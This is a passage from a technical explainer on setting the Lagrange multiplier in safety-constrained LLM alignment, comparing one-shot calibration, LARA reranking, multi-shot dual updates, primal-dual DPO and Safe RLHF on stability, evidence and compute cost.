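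Its minimum is at λ\*. The slope is d minus the average cost of π_λ. The curvature is the cost sensitivity s, which is never negative, so the function is convex and a binary search can find the minimum. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1 and a limit of 0, a search between 0 and 4 starts at λ = 2, where the average cost is almost −1, so λ is too high. It then moves to λ = 1, where the cost is almost 1, and finally to λ = 1.5, where the cost is exactly 0.

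Huang and colleagues first used this formula to find the multiplier λ, then trained the policy once with λ fixed. The search needs only answers sampled from the starting model, because changing λ changes only their weights.

Chittepu and colleagues applied the same calculation without any later training. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and searched for the λ that made the weighted average cost equal the limit. It then used this λ to choose among several answers from the frozen model to each new prompt. On Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, smaller values of λ violated the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For methods that steer the model token by token, the calculated λ is only a heuristic, because π_λ describes the probabilities of complete answers.

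The calibration can also show before training that a limit is too strict. For the Llama model, no λ met a limit of −5. But 20 samples can easily miss a rare safe answer that training might make common, so a trained model could still meet the limit.

LARA has a finite-sample guarantee, but the required sample size is enormous. With β = 0.1, rewards of up to 5, costs of up to 1 and a search range up to λ = 2, the error bound contains a factor of e²⁸⁰. The measured costs, which were within 0.14 of each binding limit, are much better evidence that the calibration works. If the calibration prompts might differ from real users' prompts, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation on resampled prompts and using one of the higher values of λ.

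### Whether a trained network reaches the calculated policy

LARA keeps the model frozen when it reranks answers, but a one-shot method that trains the network afterwards also depends on training to bring the network close to π_λ. PPO may stop too early, or the network may be unable to represent π_λ. During training, the policy can learn to give answers that the starting model almost never gave. If the reward and cost models score those answers wrongly, the λ calculated from the original samples is no longer the right value.

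Even a small error in λ matters when the cost sensitivity is high. In the two-answer example, using λ = 1.6 instead of 1.5 lowers the average cost of π_λ from 0 to −0.76. Dual ascent would correct this excess caution by lowering λ. A one-shot method needs a separate check, such as measuring the finished model's average cost, and may need retraining with a corrected λ.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* makes a related criticism of the theory of Huang and colleagues, which makes the hard-to-verify assumption that the best policy under the learned cost model also meets the limit. A comparison with Safe RLHF's seven fixed weights also does not show whether one-shot training works, because Dai and colleagues did not calculate any of those weights from the dual function.

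In the LARA experiments, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama, according to both the learned scores and GPT-4o-mini. But Safe RLHF retrained the model and LARA did not, so this result does not show that an adaptive multiplier is better than a calculated one. A fair test would train two copies of the same model with PPO, one with λ fixed at the calculated value and the other with dual ascent.

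### Changing the multiplier only after the policy adapts

A compromise is to keep the feedback but update λ less often. Zhang and others (2025), a different group from the one that modified the PID integral, extended the one-shot method into a multi-shot one, which trains the policy almost to its optimum for the current λ, measures the cost, changes λ and trains again. According to the primal-dual DPO paper, their theory concentrates on the gap that arises because a neural network cannot represent every policy.

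In the lag model, simultaneous updates make the swings grow unless ηs stays below 1. If the policy adapts fully before each measurement, its lag disappears and the violation is −s times the error in λ. Each dual update then multiplies that error by 1 − ηs, so the bound on ηs rises to 2. With s = 2, a dual step of 0.4 shrinks the error to a fifth without overshooting. A step of 0.75 overshoots but halves the error, and a step of 1.2 makes it 40% larger each time, with alternating sign. λ can therefore still oscillate without policy lag if the dual step is too large.

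It also takes many policy updates to adapt. The table shows the largest dual step that avoids oscillation when the policy closes 5% of the gap per update, s is 2, and each dual update uses fresh answers.

| Policy updates per dual update | Share of the gap closed | Largest η without oscillation | Same η per policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.13 | 0.0063 |
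| 60 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.0054 |

If λ changes only once every 20 policy updates, the dual step can be 20 times larger, but λ then moves no faster per policy update. At these step sizes, the error also shrinks at the same rate per policy update in all three cases. In the lag model, rare updates therefore leave the policy over the limit for about as long as frequent updates with a small η.

Rare dual updates let a developer measure cost more thoroughly each time, which reduces noise without adding delay inside the loop. The safe step size also depends mainly on s, so knowing how quickly the policy responds matters less. Each round produces a clean pair of λ and average cost, so once the developer has found one λ that is too low and another that is too high, they can search between them.

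### Primal-dual DPO

Primal-dual DPO follows this pattern without using PPO to train the policy. It first applies DPO to helpfulness comparisons, which produces a helpful model π_r. The closed-form policies for r and r − λc then imply that

$$c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

An answer has a high cost if the constrained policy, π_λ, gives it much less probability than the helpful model, π_r, does. The method can therefore train π_λ directly on pairs labelled by which answer is more harmful. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the safer answer preferred, π_r as the reference model and a KL coefficient of β/λ. As λ approaches zero, that coefficient grows without bound and π_λ approaches π_r. The formula is undefined at λ = 0, a value the theoretical algorithm allows.

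In the theoretical version, each of K rounds trains a new policy to its optimum, estimates that policy's cost and updates the capped multiplier λ. The guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, so the method has no last-iterate guarantee, even though each policy is fully trained before λ changes. Part of the error shrinks as 1/√K, so halving that part requires four times as many complete training runs.

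To test a simpler version, the researchers trained separate models with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and 4, then continued training the λ = 2 model with an adaptive multiplier. They measured violations with a published cost model. The adaptive run lasted 20 steps and took less than an hour on four GPUs.

They scored the models with learned reward and cost models. On the TruthfulQA questions, which test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, both versions beat all the other methods, including one from Huang and colleagues with λ = 3.2. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the adaptive version clearly improved on the λ = 2 model but did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. They did not run a control that continued training for the same hour with λ fixed at 2, so the improvement could have come from the extra training or the added cost model.

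### Computing cost

The dual update in Safe RLHF is a short calculation on costs the training code already has, so removing it saves almost no computation by itself. The methods differ much more in how many training runs they need and how many answers they sample.

| Method | Main computation |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | one PPO run per round, with separate value functions for reward and cost |
| CS-RLHF | one similar PPO run for each penalty weight tried |
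| RePO | one similar PPO run for each cap tried |
| One-shot training | sampled calibration answers, then one training run |
| LARA with reranking | sampled calibration answers, no training, and several answers to every user prompt |
| Multi-shot training | one long stretch of policy training per dual update |
| Primal-dual DPO, fixed λ | one helpful model, then one further DPO run for each λ tried |

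LARA's calibration used 40,000 answers. A 300-step Safe RLHF run with 256 answers per step samples about 77,000 and also updates the network on them. Calculating λ first therefore saves compute if it replaces even one extra training run. With λ fixed, PPO can also use a single value function for r − λc, which saves memory. Reranking moves computation to deployment, where a model with 20 candidates must generate 20 answers for every one that a user sees.

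Five multi-shot rounds would take 50 to 100 hours on eight GPUs if each took as long as a Safe RLHF round, although starting each from the previous policy should shorten the later ones. Primal-dual DPO needs much less hardware. Its fixed-λ models trained on a single 96-gigabyte GPU, which the researchers say is too small for Safe RLHF.
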